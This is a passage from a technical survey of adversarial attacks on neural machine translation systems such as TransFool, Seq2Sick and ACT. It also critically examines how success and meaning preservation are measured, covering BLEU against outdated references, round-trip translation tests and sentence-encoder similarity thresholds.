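4. It translates each new sentence and stops if the BLEU score is at most 0.4 of the original translation's score. Otherwise it goes back to the first step, for up to 500 rounds.

The memory in the third step keeps the search from getting stuck. Take a word at (1, 0) and a neighbour at (0.9, 0.3), and suppose that the FC layer changes nothing and each gradient step adds 0.05 to the second entry. After one step, the vector is at (1, 0.05) and the nearest token is still the original. If the attack projected every time, it would return to (1, 0) and repeat the same step forever. Because the original sentence is already in memory, the vector isn't reset and the steps add up. At (1, 0.20),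 its cosine similarity is 0.992 with the neighbour and 0.981 with the original, so the projection picks the neighbour and the attack has a new sentence to test.

Although the gradient moves every vector, most of them project back to their original tokens. An average search translates 27 candidate sentences.

### TransFool's results

Sadrizadeh and colleagues attacked Marian, a family of Transformer models that each handle one language pair, and mBART50, a single Transformer model for 50 languages. They used 3,003 test sentences each for English–French and English–German, from the WMT14 news translation task, and 2,000 for English–Chinese from OPUS-100, a mixed multilingual collection. An attack succeeds if it cuts the translation's BLEU score by more than half. The results for Marian English–French were as follows, with similarity measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder and perplexity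 by GPT-2 large.

| Attack | Success | Fall in BLEU | Similarity, all | Similarity, successes | Perplexity, all | Perplexity, successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 57% | 0.85 | 0.83 | 182 | 230 |
| kNN | 36.5% | 36% | 0.82 | 0.76 | 390 | 747 |
| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 21% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 175 | 649 |

Averaging over all sentences makes the weaker attacks look better than they are, because a failed attack often leaves a sentence nearly intact, which raises average similarity and lowers average perplexity. When only successful examples are counted, Seq2Sick's similarity drops from 0.75 to 0.56, while TransFool's hardly changes.

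The attacks ranked in the same order by success rate for the other two target languages and for mBART50, where TransFool succeeded on 57.5 to 62.9 per cent of sentences. TransFool's advantage in similarity was less consistent. Against mBART50, kNN scored slightly higher than TransFool for French (0.85 to 0.84) and German (0.86 to 0.83), although TransFool scored higher for both languages on two other similarity metrics, BERTScore and BLEURT-20.

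The comparison favours TransFool in two ways. Sadrizadeh and colleagues adapted Seq2Sick, a targeted attack, to an untargeted task. They also chose TransFool's settings using the first 1,000 sentences of the English–French test set, which are part of the main evaluation. This overlap is probably a minor problem, because TransFool's success rate against Marian was just as high for other target languages, including Russian (75.8 per cent) and Czech (68.8 per cent).

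A more serious question is how much of the damage consists of translation errors. BLEU fell by 57 per cent on English–French, but chrF fell by only 23 per cent, so the new translations still shared much of their spelling with the reference. The published examples are mixed. In one bad failure, mBART50 left out the whole sentence about a man flying past the Monserrate Sanctuary in a wingsuit after TransFool changed the sanctuary's name to "Interesserrage".

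Another example replaces four words in a sentence about devices that track drivers: "devices" becomes "vehicles", "controversial" becomes "unjustified", "state" becomes "city" and "outdated" becomes "clearer". The German output translates all four new words correctly, and its only other change is a different but good phrase for "major roads". A third example alters a room number, a fax number and the title "Ms." in a United Nations notice, and the Chinese output reproduces the altered details. These two translations match the reference less well because the meaning of each source text has changed.

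### What the language-model embeddings contribute

Sadrizadeh and colleagues tested the borrowed embeddings by running two attacks with and without them on Marian English–French. For TransFool, they re-tuned the settings to make the success rates nearly equal.

| Attack and embeddings | Success | Similarity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool, language model | 69.5% | 0.85 | 177 |
| TransFool, translation system | 68.3% | 0.78 | 193 |
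| kNN, language model | 32.1% | 0.85 | 247 |
| kNN, translation system | 36.7% | 0.82 | 376 |

Without the language-model embeddings, TransFool's similarity fell from 0.85 to 0.78 at nearly the same success rate. This version turned the Oregon sentence into one about "Custom" enlisting "Disk drivers". The kNN attack also benefits from the embeddings, which suggests that they help in general and not only within TransFool's objective, though they make the kNN attack somewhat less successful.

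The embeddings account for most of the gap in similarity between TransFool and Seq2Sick, but hardly any of the gap in success rate. Without them, TransFool still succeeded on 68 per cent of sentences, against Seq2Sick's 27 per cent, and its similarity was 0.78, only a little above Seq2Sick's 0.75. Sadrizadeh and colleagues call the embeddings the main difference between the two attacks, but the remaining gaps must come from other differences, such as the loss, the settings or the adaptation of Seq2Sick to a new task.

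Training the language model further on the translation data made the attack's sentences more fluent, lowering their perplexity from 177 to 152, but it also reduced the attack's success rate from 69.5 to 61.1 per cent.

### Learning a distribution over tokens

TransFool returns to real tokens in almost every round. The attack in *A Relaxed Optimization Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation Models* (Sadrizadeh, Barbier and colleagues, 2023) does so only at the end. It first learns a probability distribution over the whole vocabulary for each position, then draws sentences from these distributions.

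The difficulty is that drawing a token is a random, all-or-nothing choice with no gradient. The attack gets round this with the Gumbel-Softmax trick. If P_{ij} is the adjustable score of token j at position i, the trick adds random noise g_{ij} and computes

$$z_{ij} = \frac{\exp\big((P_{ij} + g_{ij})/\tau\big)}{\sum_v \exp\big((P_{iv} + g_{iv})/\tau\big)}$$

where τ is a temperature. Suppose that three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, which correspond to probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the noise raises the second score to 2.6 and the first only to 2.1, a temperature of 0.2 gives the second token a weight of 0.92 and the first 0.08. The result is nearly a definite choice of the second token, but it changes smoothly with the scores. The attack feeds the translation system the corresponding mixture of embeddings, 92 per cent of one and 8 per cent of the other, and computes gradients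 as usual.

The objective has a damage term and a similarity term but no separate fluency term. The similarity term accounts for context because the language model processes the whole sentence before the attack compares the vectors. The attack also gives rare tokens more weight, so changing a rare word is penalised more than changing a common one. WSLS does nearly the opposite, since it favours changing high-saliency words.

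After 100 rounds of optimisation, the attack draws 100 sentences and keeps the one whose translation has the lowest BLEU score. On 1,000 sentences from an earlier WMT news set, it succeeded against Marian English–French 71.8 per cent of the time, with a similarity of 0.85 and a perplexity of 229. These results are close to TransFool's, but the test sentences differ and Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not run the two attacks side by side. The gain in speed is clearer, with the attack taking about 8 seconds per sentence on the same type of processor, compared with 26 for TransFool and 39 for Seq2Sick.

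The attack makes its final choice among the 100 samples by damage alone. An attacker could easily reject dissimilar samples before choosing, which would make similarity a constraint instead of a penalty, but somewhat fewer attacks would succeed.

One of the paper's examples changes the "Migration and Integration working group" to "working Players". Marian then left the whole name in English in its German translation, which is reasonable for a name that makes no sense. The attack also depends on how well the language model fits the type of text. On passages from books, which resemble Wikipedia less than news or parliamentary debates do, similarity fell to 0.79 and perplexity rose to 377.

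### Forcing a keyword into the translation

Sadrizadeh, Dabiri Aghdam and colleagues (2023), in *Targeted Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, apply TransFool's machinery to a targeted goal. The damage term becomes the training loss for a chosen keyword t at one position of the output, and the similarity term stays the same. There is no fluency term. In every round, the attack picks the output position where the keyword is closest to winning:

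$$k = \arg\min_i \Big(\max_j z_{i,j} - z_{i,t}\Big)$$

If the leading word has a logit of 9 at two positions and the keyword has 3 at the first and 7 at the second, the attack targets the second position, where the gap between the two words is smaller. Success rates dropped sharply when the position was kept fixed. The attack first gives similarity a heavy weight of 10. If that fails, it retries with a weight of 4, and then 1.

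One test used the word for "war" in French or German as the keyword. The others used the 2nd, 10th or 100th most probable token at the easiest position. Success means only that the keyword appears in the translation.

| Keyword | French: new attack | French: Seq2Sick | German: new attack | German: Seq2Sick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "war" | 99.3% | 86.7% | 83.8% | 27.4% |
| 2nd most probable | 76.1% | 69.3% | 78.6% | 68.7% |
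| 10th | 80.8% | 63.9% | 75.3% | 61.7% |
| 100th | 85.5% | 61.9% | 80.8% | 62.6% |

The new attack succeeded on over 75 per cent of sentences in every case, with an average similarity between 0.77 and 0.91 among the successes. But a keyword can appear in a translation without being a mistake. In Sadrizadeh and colleagues' example, where the keyword was the second most probable token, changing "bureaucracy" to "workforce" turned the French for "rescue package" from "plan de sauvetage" into "programme de sauvetage", which is also an acceptable translation. The second most probable token will often be a synonym of the most probable one, so some of these successes are not translation errors.

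A keyword in the output can also be a correct translation of a word that the attack put into the source. In *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks For Neural Machine Translation*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how often this happens by running Seq2Sick's keyword attack on an English–Chinese system and looking up each keyword in a bilingual dictionary. The attack succeeded 59.2 per cent of the time, but 44.2 per cent of its adversarial examples were invalid because the altered sentence contained an English translation of the keyword. That leaves a valid success rate of about 33 per cent.

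Wu and colleagues did not test the 2023 keyword attack, but they point out that it uses the same definition of success. Only the similarity penalty in its objective counts against writing "war" into the English sentence to get "guerre" in the French, and the attack relaxes that penalty whenever it fails. The 99.3 per cent success rate for "guerre" is therefore an upper limit on the rate of real errors.

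Their remedy is to choose a word in the source, forbid any change to it, and count an attack as successful only if none of the word's dictionary translations appears in the output. The rest of the sentence may change meaning as long as it stays fluent, because the test no longer uses the old reference. Under these rules, their Gumbel-Softmax attack succeeded in 72.9 per cent of cases against a Transformer, and an adapted Seq2Sick in 47.2 per cent. The test would still count a correct translation as an error if the dictionary lacked it. Human raters also found only 34 per cent of the Gumbel-Softmax attack's sentences fully meaningful, and another 60 per cent "mediocre".

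*NMT-Obfuscator Attack* (2024) uses gradient projection for another goal, which is to find a single word that, when inserted into a text, makes the translation system skip a sentence.

### Attacking a system through another one

All of these attacks need gradients, which commercial translation services don't provide, but an adversarial example for one model often works on another. Sadrizadeh and colleagues use this by computing TransFool's gradients on a reference model, Marian. They send each new candidate to the black-box target and stop when the target's BLEU score is low enough. They compared this method with WSLS, which doesn't use gradients, in attacks on mBART50.

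| Language pair | TransFool: success | TransFool: queries | WSLS: success | WSLS: queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English–French | 70.2% | 27 | 56.2% | 1,423 |
| English–German | 66.8% | 23 | 44.3% | 1,262 |
| English–Chinese | 63.3% | 36 | 40.0% | 1,782 |

For English–French, TransFool took 43 seconds per sentence and WSLS took 1,905. Their similarity scores were nearly the same (0.85 and 0.84), but TransFool changed 17 per cent of the tokens and WSLS changed 31 per cent. The success rates are less comparable than the query counts, because WSLS is designed to damage round-trip translations and this test scored it against reference translations. WSLS's success rate also depends on its back-translation model, and rose from 44.3 to 51.7 per cent for English–German with a stronger one.

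The relaxed attack transfers in much the same way. It optimises its distributions on Marian, draws 100 sentences from them and tests each on the target, so it always uses 100 queries. It succeeded on 66.3 per cent of English–French sentences against mBART50.

Attacks transfer even between systems that translate into different languages. With gradients from Marian's English–German model, TransFool succeeded on 60.5 per cent of sentences against Marian's English–French model. The rate was 66.2 per cent in the other direction. Against Google Translate, it was 67.8 per cent for French, and 67.4 per cent for German with gradients from the French model. The daily query limit ruled out a comparison with WSLS on Google Translate.

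Sadrizadeh and colleagues conclude that TransFool finds failure modes that different systems share. That is plausible, but changes in meaning could also explain part of the effect. If an attack changes a sentence's meaning, for example by altering a fax number, the correct translation will no longer match the old reference, so the score will fall for every system and language. Consistent with this explanation, TransFool did better against mBART50 with Marian's gradients (70.2 per cent for French) than with mBART50's own (60.7 per cent). Different settings might also explain that gap, and the paper's back-translation test suggests that at least some of the damage is real.

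An attacker without a suitable reference model can build one. Wallace, Stern and Song's *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems* (2020) sends sentences to the target system and trains an imitation model on the translations. The attacker then uses the imitation model's gradients to construct adversarial sentences and tries them on the target system. The paper also includes attacks that drop the requirement to preserve meaning, such as universal triggers, which are snippets of text that mislead the system when added to any input, and nonsense inputs that produce malicious translations.

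### Later tests

Apart from the experiments with Google Translate, the results for TransFool and its two related attacks come from one research group's tests on Marian and mBART50. Later work has rerun some of the attacks, though not TransFool. Xue, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Vision-fused Attack*, tested Seq2Sick and the 2023 keyword attack on Marian models that translate from Chinese and Japanese into English. They counted an attack as successful when BLEU fell by more than half. The keyword attack succeeded on 21 to 31 per cent of sentences and Seq2Sick on 3 to 23 per cent. Seq2Sick's lowest figure was for Japanese, where it left most sentences almost unchanged.

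These rates and the 75 per cent in the original paper measure different things, so they don't conflict. Inserting a single keyword doesn't necessarily ruin a translation, and that paper's successful attacks lowered BLEU by only 17 to 29 per cent on average.

The human study by Xue and colleagues casts greater doubt on the claim that such attacks preserve meaning. They showed 105 people 20 successful examples from each attack and asked whether the changes got in the way of understanding. For texts that were still understandable, they then asked whether the meaning matched the original. On average, people accepted 4.3 of the 20 examples from the keyword attack and 3.9 from Seq2Sick.

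## Deciding whether the translation has failed

Most studies judge an attack by scoring the new translation against the original reference, which is no longer valid if the attack has changed the meaning of the source. Researchers have tried to correct for this by also measuring how much the source changed, or by not using the original reference.

### How an outdated reference affects the score

In TransFool's Oregon–Quebec example, Marian translated the new name correctly but wrongly dropped "the most eager" and the recruiting. Its French for the original sentence begins "Le plus avide est l'Oregon, qui recrute" ("The most eager is Oregon, which is recruiting"), while its French for the altered sentence begins "Le Québec, qui fait partie de" ("Quebec, which is part of"). In the second translation, Quebec is only part of the experiment and has 5,000 drivers. Sadrizadeh and colleagues mark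 correct and mistaken changes in different colours in their published examples, but their success rate counts both.

One can roughly estimate how much each kind of change contributes by counting the word sequences each version shares with the reference, ignoring punctuation.

| French version | Shared pairs | Shared triples |
|---|---|---|
| Original translation | 5 | 1 |
| The same, with only the name changed | 3 | 0 |
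| Actual translation after the attack | 2 | 0 |

Two of the three lost pairs, and the only triple, contain "l'Oregon", so they would have disappeared no matter how well the system had translated the new sentence. One correctly changed name can therefore remove several matches.

Zhang and colleagues give a more extreme case with another version of their sentence about the conference chairman. The attack changed "high and new technologies" to "high-level leadership" and "development" to "growth". The system translated both changes correctly, and its one clear error, leaving out America, was also in its translation of the original sentence. Yet BLEU against the old reference fell from 39.2 to 2.9, so the attack would count as successful in a study that defines success as at least halving the BLEU score.

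### Weighing the target against the source

Michel and colleagues keep the old reference but set the damage to the translation against the change in the source. Let s_tgt be a similarity score between two texts in the target language, such as chrF on a scale from 0 to 1. The relative decrease is

$$d_{tgt} = \frac{s_{tgt}(y, f(x)) - s_{tgt}(y, f(x'))}{s_{tgt}(y, f(x))}$$

or 0 if the new translation scores at least as well as the old one. Dividing by the original score makes language pairs comparable. A fall from 60 to 40 on an easy pair and a fall from 45 to 30 on a hard one are both a loss of a third.

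With s_src as the similarity between the two source sentences, the success of the attack is

$$S = s_{src}(x, x') + d_{tgt}$$

The attack reduces the source's similarity by 1 − s_src. S is above 1 exactly when d_tgt, the fraction of its score that the translation loses, is greater than 1 − s_src, which means that the attack has damaged the target more than the source. If the source similarity is 0.8, the translation has to lose more than 20 per cent of its score for S to exceed 1.

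Michel and colleagues illustrate this with two French sentences that CharSwap misspelled. The first, about filing more lawsuits, has three misspelled words, including "dierctement" for "directement", and its translation became ".. de plus." The source chrF is 0.81 and the relative decrease is 0.84, so S = 1.65. The second sentence, "C'était en Juillet 1969", became "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969". Its source chrF is 0.54 and its relative decrease is 0, so S = 0.54 and the attack counts as a failure.

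Both halves of that second score are questionable. Anyone who reads French can still read the altered sentence, but its chrF is low because two of its four words are misspelled and each swap breaks many character sequences. "Juillet" contains five three-letter sequences, and only two of them ("lle" and "let") survive in "Jiullet". On the target side, the output changed from "This was in July 1969" to "This is. in 1969", losing the month. But the score showed no damage, because the reference reads "This is from July, 1969" and the new output gained a match on "is".

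Michel and colleagues compared chrF, METEOR (an overlap score that recognises synonyms) and BLEU with human ratings of similarity. For 900 pairs of original and altered French sentences, their correlations with the ratings were 0.59, 0.44 and 0.42 respectively. For 1,200 pairs of English references and translations, they were 0.50, 0.48 and 0.36. chrF matched the ratings best in both sets, but its correlation was only 0.38 for the misspelled French sentences, compared with about 0.6 for word substitutions.

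A high S doesn't prove that the translation is wrong, either, because neither term of the sum involves a correct translation of the new sentence. In Zhang and colleagues' correctly translated sentence about leadership, the altered Chinese has a BLEU score of 0.61 against the original, and the relative decrease is 0.93, so S would be 1.54 if both terms used BLEU. chrF would probably give a less extreme figure.

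### Translating there and back

Zhang and colleagues' round-trip test needs no reference. A second system g, the backward model, makes the return translation, and the score compares how well the original and altered sentences survive the trip:

$$E(x, x') = \mathrm{sim}(x, g(f(x))) - \mathrm{sim}(x', g(f(x')))$$

The similarity score is BLEU. The altered sentence, x′, counts as adversarial if E reaches a chosen threshold, provided that the system translated the original, x, well and that x remained similar after its own round trip. The 96 per cent reduction reported for the search method WSLS is the average of E divided by its first term. Since x′ is compared only with its own round-trip translation, it doesn't have to mean the same as x.

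Using BLEU weakens the test. In one Google Translate error, the Chinese translation of "John Biden just win the election" stayed the same when "win" was changed to "lost". Suppose the backward model returns "John Biden just won the election" both times. Each source sentence then differs from its round trip by one word in the same position, so the two BLEU scores are equal and E is 0. BLEU penalizes replacing "lost" with "won" no more than correcting "win" to "won", so the test would not count the worst mistake in the paper as a failure.

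Round-trip translation can also hide errors. If the system copies a word into its output without translating it, the word may well come back unchanged and count as a match.

The backward model needs to be reliable too. For Chinese, Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on the same test sets that they attacked, and it averaged a BLEU score of 83, about twice that of the systems under attack. Such a model will probably restore familiar sentences better than unseen altered ones, which would inflate E. This can't explain most of the effect, because WSLS still reduced round-trip BLEU by 92 per cent for English–German, where the backward model had trained on earlier years' test sets.

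### A second round trip

Lai, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation*, object that a bad round trip may be caused by the backward model. In their example, a Chinese sentence describing a ship as "a huge warship" is altered to describe it as "a light warship". The system under attack correctly translates the altered sentence as "Aegis is a light warship", but the round trip fails because the backward model turns this into the Chinese for "a huge warship".

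Their remedy is to start a second round trip from the target side.

1. Translate the altered sentence to get y′ = f(x′).
2. Translate y′ back and compare g(y′) with x′. Relative to the original sentence's round trip, the similarity must fall by more than a threshold β.
3. Translate g(y′) forward again and compare f(g(y′)) with y′. Relative to the same trip for the human translation y, the similarity must fall by less than a threshold γ.

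The two relative falls are

$$\Delta_{src} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(x', g(y'))}{\mathrm{sim}(x, g(f(x)))} \qquad \Delta_{tgt} = 1 - \frac{\mathrm{sim}(y', f(g(y')))}{\mathrm{sim}(y, f(g(y)))}$$

The example passes if Δ_src > β and Δ_tgt < γ. If the second trip returns something close to y′, the backward model has presumably preserved the meaning of y′, so the first trip must have failed because of f. In the warship example, the second trip ends in "Aegis is a huge warship", which doesn't match y′, so the example fails the test if γ is small enough.

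Lai and colleagues ran both tests on altered sentences from their training data. Of the examples that had passed the first test, the second rejected 23 per cent for Chinese–English, 12.5 per cent for English–German and 10.5 per cent for English–French. The thresholds were fairly loose. For Chinese, β was 0.01, so a 1 per cent fall in round-trip BLEU was enough to pass the first test, and nearly 99 per cent of the sentences passed.

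The second trip uses f, the system under attack, to help judge the backward model, g. If f mistranslates g(y′), the test rejects a genuine example, as Lai and colleagues acknowledge. The test also tends to reject examples on which both systems fail, although Lai and colleagues count these as genuine. Errors can also cancel out if g distorts y′ and f happens to reverse the distortion.

BLEU remains a problem in both directions. In the example that illustrates the method, the attack changes "reasonable" to a Chinese idiom that means roughly "seeking truth from facts". The system translates the idiom as "more practical", and the backward model translates that into a different Chinese phrase for "practical". The example passes the test because the first trip changes the wording and the second reproduces "more practical" exactly. But "more practical" is a fair translation of the idiom, so the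 test has probably counted a paraphrase as a failure.

Lai and colleagues report that the attacked system's BLEU score averaged 11.2 without the second test and 8.0 with γ at −10, which they take as evidence that a stricter γ finds more effective examples. At that setting, y′ must score more than 11 times as high on the second trip as the human translation did. Similarity can't exceed 1, so the human translation must have scored below about 0.09. The stricter test may therefore mostly select sentences that the systems translated badly before the attack.

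### TransFool's own check

Sadrizadeh and colleagues used a round trip to test whether TransFool damages translation or only changes the content of the source. They replaced BLEU with BLEURT-20. *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization* (2025) describes BLEURT-20 as a learned metric that scores how similar a translation is to a reference. The averages for Marian English–French were as follows:

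| Pair compared | BLEURT-20 |
|---|---|
| Original English and its round trip | 0.81 |
| Altered English and its round trip | 0.73 |
| Original and altered English | 0.66 |
| Their French translations | 0.49 |

The first two rows are evidence of real damage, because they don't use the old reference, but the damage looks modest. In a separate run that used BLEURT-20 to judge success, the score against the old reference fell from 0.73 to 0.32, about five times the drop in the round trip. The two drops aren't directly comparable, since a round trip can hide errors, but the gap suggests that much of the apparent damage could come from the outdated reference. Lai and colleagues' objection also applies to the round trip, because the backward model may have struggled with unusual French.

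The last two rows are harder to interpret. Sadrizadeh and colleagues take the gap between 0.66 and 0.49 as further evidence that the attack fooled the system. But correct translations could also be less alike than their sources. Changing a word in French may also require changing an article or an ending, and a BLEURT-20 score may not mean the same thing in French as in English. A useful control would be to have people translate both English sentences and compare the results.

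A human survey tested more directly whether the translation had failed. Volunteers rated how well a French sentence translated the altered English sentence. The French was either the reference translation of the original sentence or the system's output. For successful attacks, the reference scored higher on average, which suggests that the changes in meaning were often small enough for it to remain usable. But the volunteers did not rate the system's translations of the original sentences in the same way, and they might have preferred the human reference even before any attack. The two raters also agreed only moderately about the references, with a correlation of 0.40.

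### How the criterion changes the success rate

An attack usually counts as successful if BLEU falls by more than half, so a fall from 60 to 29 counts the same as a fall from 8 to 3. TransFool's success rate was 72.6 per cent with BLEURT-20 in place of BLEU, close to the 69.4 per cent in the main test, so BLEU's inability to recognise synonyms doesn't seem to explain the result. However, both metrics still compared the output with the reference translation of the original sentence.

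A keyword test needs no reference translation, but Wu and colleagues found that it often counts correct translations as successful attacks. Michel and colleagues had already suggested adapting s_src, their measure of source similarity, to check that the altered source contains no translation of the keyword. Wu and colleagues later used a dictionary to make a similar check.

The fourth criterion is whether the translation has changed category. Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard (2023), in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation*, run a classifier on the French or German output and try to change the label it assigns, for example from negative to positive for a film review. Their attack, ACT, adapts TextFooler and BAE, two word-replacement attacks on text classifiers.

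Flipping the label alone could mean that the attack has fooled the classifier and left the translation correct. ACT therefore has two goals. The BLEU score between the old and new translations must be below 0.4, and the classifier must be confident in the new label:

$$\max_{i \neq z} w'_i - w'_z > 2$$

Here z is the original class and w′ contains the classifier's logits for the new translation. Logits of 3 for "positive" and 0.5 for "negative" would pass, since the gap is 2.5. A second classifier, which the attack never uses, then determines whether the attack succeeded.

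The same attacks on Marian English–French produce very different results under this criterion. The test sentences also differ, because the BLEU column repeats the results on news sentences, while the other two columns use standard classification datasets.

| Attack | BLEU halved | Class changed: film reviews | Class changed: news topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| TransFool | 69.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| kNN | 36.5% | 9.0% | 2.0% |
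| Seq2Sick | 27.0% | 2.1% | – |
| ACT, from TextFooler | – | 40.2% | 22.8% |
| ACT, from BAE | – | 38.1% | 7.6% |

ACT has an advantage partly because the other attacks weren't designed to change the class. TransFool's low figures don't mean its translations were good, because a translated news report can leave out "the most eager" and still be about the same topic.

Some of ACT's successful attacks cause clear translation errors. When ACT changed "unflinchingly bleak and desperate" to "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting", Marian produced French that means "light and moving, endless". TextFooler without ACT's changes produced "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting", which was translated faithfully into French, but the classifier wrongly labelled the translation positive. ACT does not perfectly separate translation errors from classifier errors, so Sadrizadeh and colleagues asked people to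 label the sentiment of 80 French translations from ACT's successful attacks.

The result, 71.3 per cent agreement, is ambiguous. The paper defines it as agreement between the raters and the dataset's original labels, but interprets it as showing that most translations had the sentiment that the classifier predicted. There are only two labels, and the examples were chosen because the predicted label had flipped, so a rater who agrees with the original label disagrees with the classifier. About 29 per cent of the successes were the classifier's mistakes if the interpretation is right, and about 71 per cent if the definition is right.

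The raters also did not check whether the altered English kept its sentiment, because earlier studies had tested this for TextFooler and BAE. But ACT gives those attacks a new goal, so they may produce different substitutions. One published example changes "a solidly entertaining little film" to "a solidly goofy little film", which is arguably less favourable. The French translation uses "dégueulasse" ("disgusting") for the film, and a reader can recognise this error without the old reference.

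### Metrics that need no reference

Studies from 2026 have started to use newer learned metrics, but some of these still use the reference translation written for the original source. *Analyzing and Improving Cross-lingual Knowledge Transfer for Machine Translation* (2026) explains that the standard version of COMET takes the source, the output and a reference together. If the source has been altered but the reference has not, the two may contradict each other.

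CometKiwi, a related metric, predicts quality from the source and the output alone, so it can compare f(x′) directly with x′. *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train a language model to rewrite English texts so that they are harder to translate. On the WMT25 test set, the average score for translations into Italian fell from 0.63 to 0.48.

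Zogaj and colleagues also trained a version against Sentinel, which estimates difficulty from the source text alone. Sentinel's score fell from −1.56 to −2.01, meaning harder text, but CometKiwi's score rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.66. The model had apparently learned to write text that Sentinel scores as difficult but that the systems translate well. CometKiwi could have similar weaknesses, and they use it both to train their main version and to evaluate it. Human raters also found lower quality in the translations into German, so exploiting the metric is unlikely to explain the whole effect.

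*Augmenting Text to Increase Translation Difficulty* (2026) reports two other learned metrics, xCOMET and MetricX, alongside human ratings. Its strongest method lowered the average xCOMET score from 0.93 to 0.82.

Such scores are hard to interpret in absolute terms. *Remedy-R* (2025) tested xCOMET on deliberately bad output and found that it gave an average of 0.82 to "translations" that only copied the source and 0.74 to empty ones. BLEU would give an empty translation zero. Attacks can cause both copying and omission, as when mBART50 left out the whole sentence about the wingsuit.

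## Sentence encoders as filters for meaning

A similarity score with a threshold is the usual automatic check on whether an altered source sentence has kept its meaning. A word-level filter compares the replacement word with the original, and a sentence-level filter compares the two sentences or the passages around the edit. Most of the evidence on how well these filters work comes from attacks on English text classifiers, though attacks on translation use the same kinds of score.

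### From two sentences to one score

A sentence encoder computes a vector for each token, usually taking the surrounding words into account, and combines these into one vector for the whole sentence, often by averaging them. Its training determines which sentences get similar vectors. The Universal Sentence Encoder (USE), which Google released in 2018, was trained on several tasks, such as predicting which sentences occur near each other and which reply follows a message. These tasks mostly reward an encoder for capturing the topic, because sentences with opposite meanings, such as "We won the match" and "We lost the match", can appear in very similar surroundings.

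For their stricter checks, Morris and colleagues used a different encoder, a version of the masked language model BERT tuned on two collections of sentence pairs. Each pair in AllNLI has a label for whether one sentence follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. The STS benchmark contains pairs that people have rated for similarity from 0 to 5, and tuning on its training set moves the cosine similarity of each pair towards the human rating divided by 5. For a pair rated 4, the target is 0.8, so if the cosine were 0.95, training would move the two vectors apart.

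The filter encodes the original and altered sentences separately, computes their cosine similarity and compares it with a threshold. TextFooler, the attack on classifiers that ACT adapts, uses a threshold of 0.878 with USE. At that threshold, an altered sentence that scores 0.90 passes and one that scores 0.85 fails, whatever the edit was.

Attacks also differ in what they compare. Chiang and Lee (2022) explain in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that TextFooler encodes only the changed word and up to seven words on either side. BAE uses the same window but compares each new version of the text with the previous version instead of the original. BAE's cosine threshold of 0.936 allows an angle of about 21° between the two vectors. Two edits in the same window could each pass and together move the text 41° from the original, a cosine of 0.75.

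### Counter-fitted word vectors

Ordinary word vectors often place antonyms close together. Counter-fitting corrects existing vectors using lists of synonyms and antonyms, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. It is designed to leave other distances mostly unchanged. TextFooler takes a word's 50 nearest neighbours in a counter-fitted space and rejects any whose cosine similarity with the original word is below 0.5.

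The correction works well for antonyms. Chiang and Lee looked up the 30 nearest neighbours of words that TextFooler had replaced in news stories, and classified them with WordNet, a database that groups English words by sense. They found no antonyms, but also few synonyms. On average, the 30 neighbours included 0.2 synonyms in the right sense, 1.0 in a wrong sense and 1.6 other forms of the same word. The remaining 27 were none of these. The neighbours of "team" include "squad", but also "computer", "appliance" and "chore".

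A minimum cosine similarity is more useful than a fixed number of neighbours. Every word has ten nearest neighbours, even a name with no synonyms, and the kNN attack on translation may use any of them. A minimum similarity can rule out every replacement for such a name.

Neither rule can distinguish between the senses of a word, because a counter-fitted vector is the same in every sentence. WordNet lists "commend" and "urge" as synonyms for different senses of "recommend", but only "commend" can replace it in "I highly recommend it". Chiang and Lee examined 26,600 replacements by PWWS, an attack that takes its candidates from WordNet and applies no similarity filter. They found that 20 per cent matched the sense in the sentence and 75 per cent were synonyms in another sense. In one example of the wrong sense, "lineage" replaced "blood" in a sentence about a scientist's analysis of a politician's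 blood.

### What a threshold means geometrically

If two vectors u and v have length 1, their cosine similarity c equals their dot product, and the squared distance between them is

$$\|u - v\|^2 = \|u\|^2 + \|v\|^2 - 2\,u\cdot v = 2 - 2c$$

A minimum cosine of c is therefore the same rule as a maximum distance of √(2 − 2c). Morris and colleagues point this out because some attacks limit distance and others limit cosine. GeneticAttack, another attack on classifiers, allows a squared distance of up to 0.5 between words. This corresponds to a minimum cosine of 0.75, which is considerably stricter than TextFooler's minimum of 0.5.

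| Minimum cosine | Maximum distance | Maximum angle | Filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 60° | TextFooler, words |
| 0.75 | 0.71 | 41° | GeneticAttack, words |
| 0.878 | 0.49 | 29° | TextFooler, sentences (USE) |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 26° | Morris and colleagues, words |
| 0.98 | 0.20 | 11° | Morris and colleagues, sentences (BERT) |

Raising a cosine threshold from 0.9 to 0.98 cuts the permitted distance by more than half, so the effect of small changes near 1 is easy to underestimate.

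How much meaning can change within a given distance depends on how the encoder arranges its sentences, not on the geometry alone. Some encoders spread sentences widely and others pack them into a narrow range. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured the similarity of original and altered sentences for TransFool, kNN and Seq2Sick on two systems and three language pairs, which gives 18 averages for each metric. The averages ranged from 0.66 to 0.90 with USE and from 0.52 to 0.76 with BLEURT-20, the learned metric. With BERTScore, which matches each token to its most similar counterpart in the other sentence, they ranged only from 0.92 to 0.97. A threshold of 0.91 would therefore accept all the BERTScore averages and none of the others, even though the three metrics were applied to the same attacks.

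Each encoder therefore needs its own threshold, preferably one set against human judgments, as Morris and colleagues' 0.9 and 0.98 were. An encoder's name can also be ambiguous. For USE, Sadrizadeh and colleagues cite a multilingual version, while Morris and colleagues cite the original English one. Chiang and Lee list the 0.98 threshold as applying to USE, but Morris and colleagues chose it for the tuned BERT encoder, so anyone who copied the number from that list would be running a different filter.

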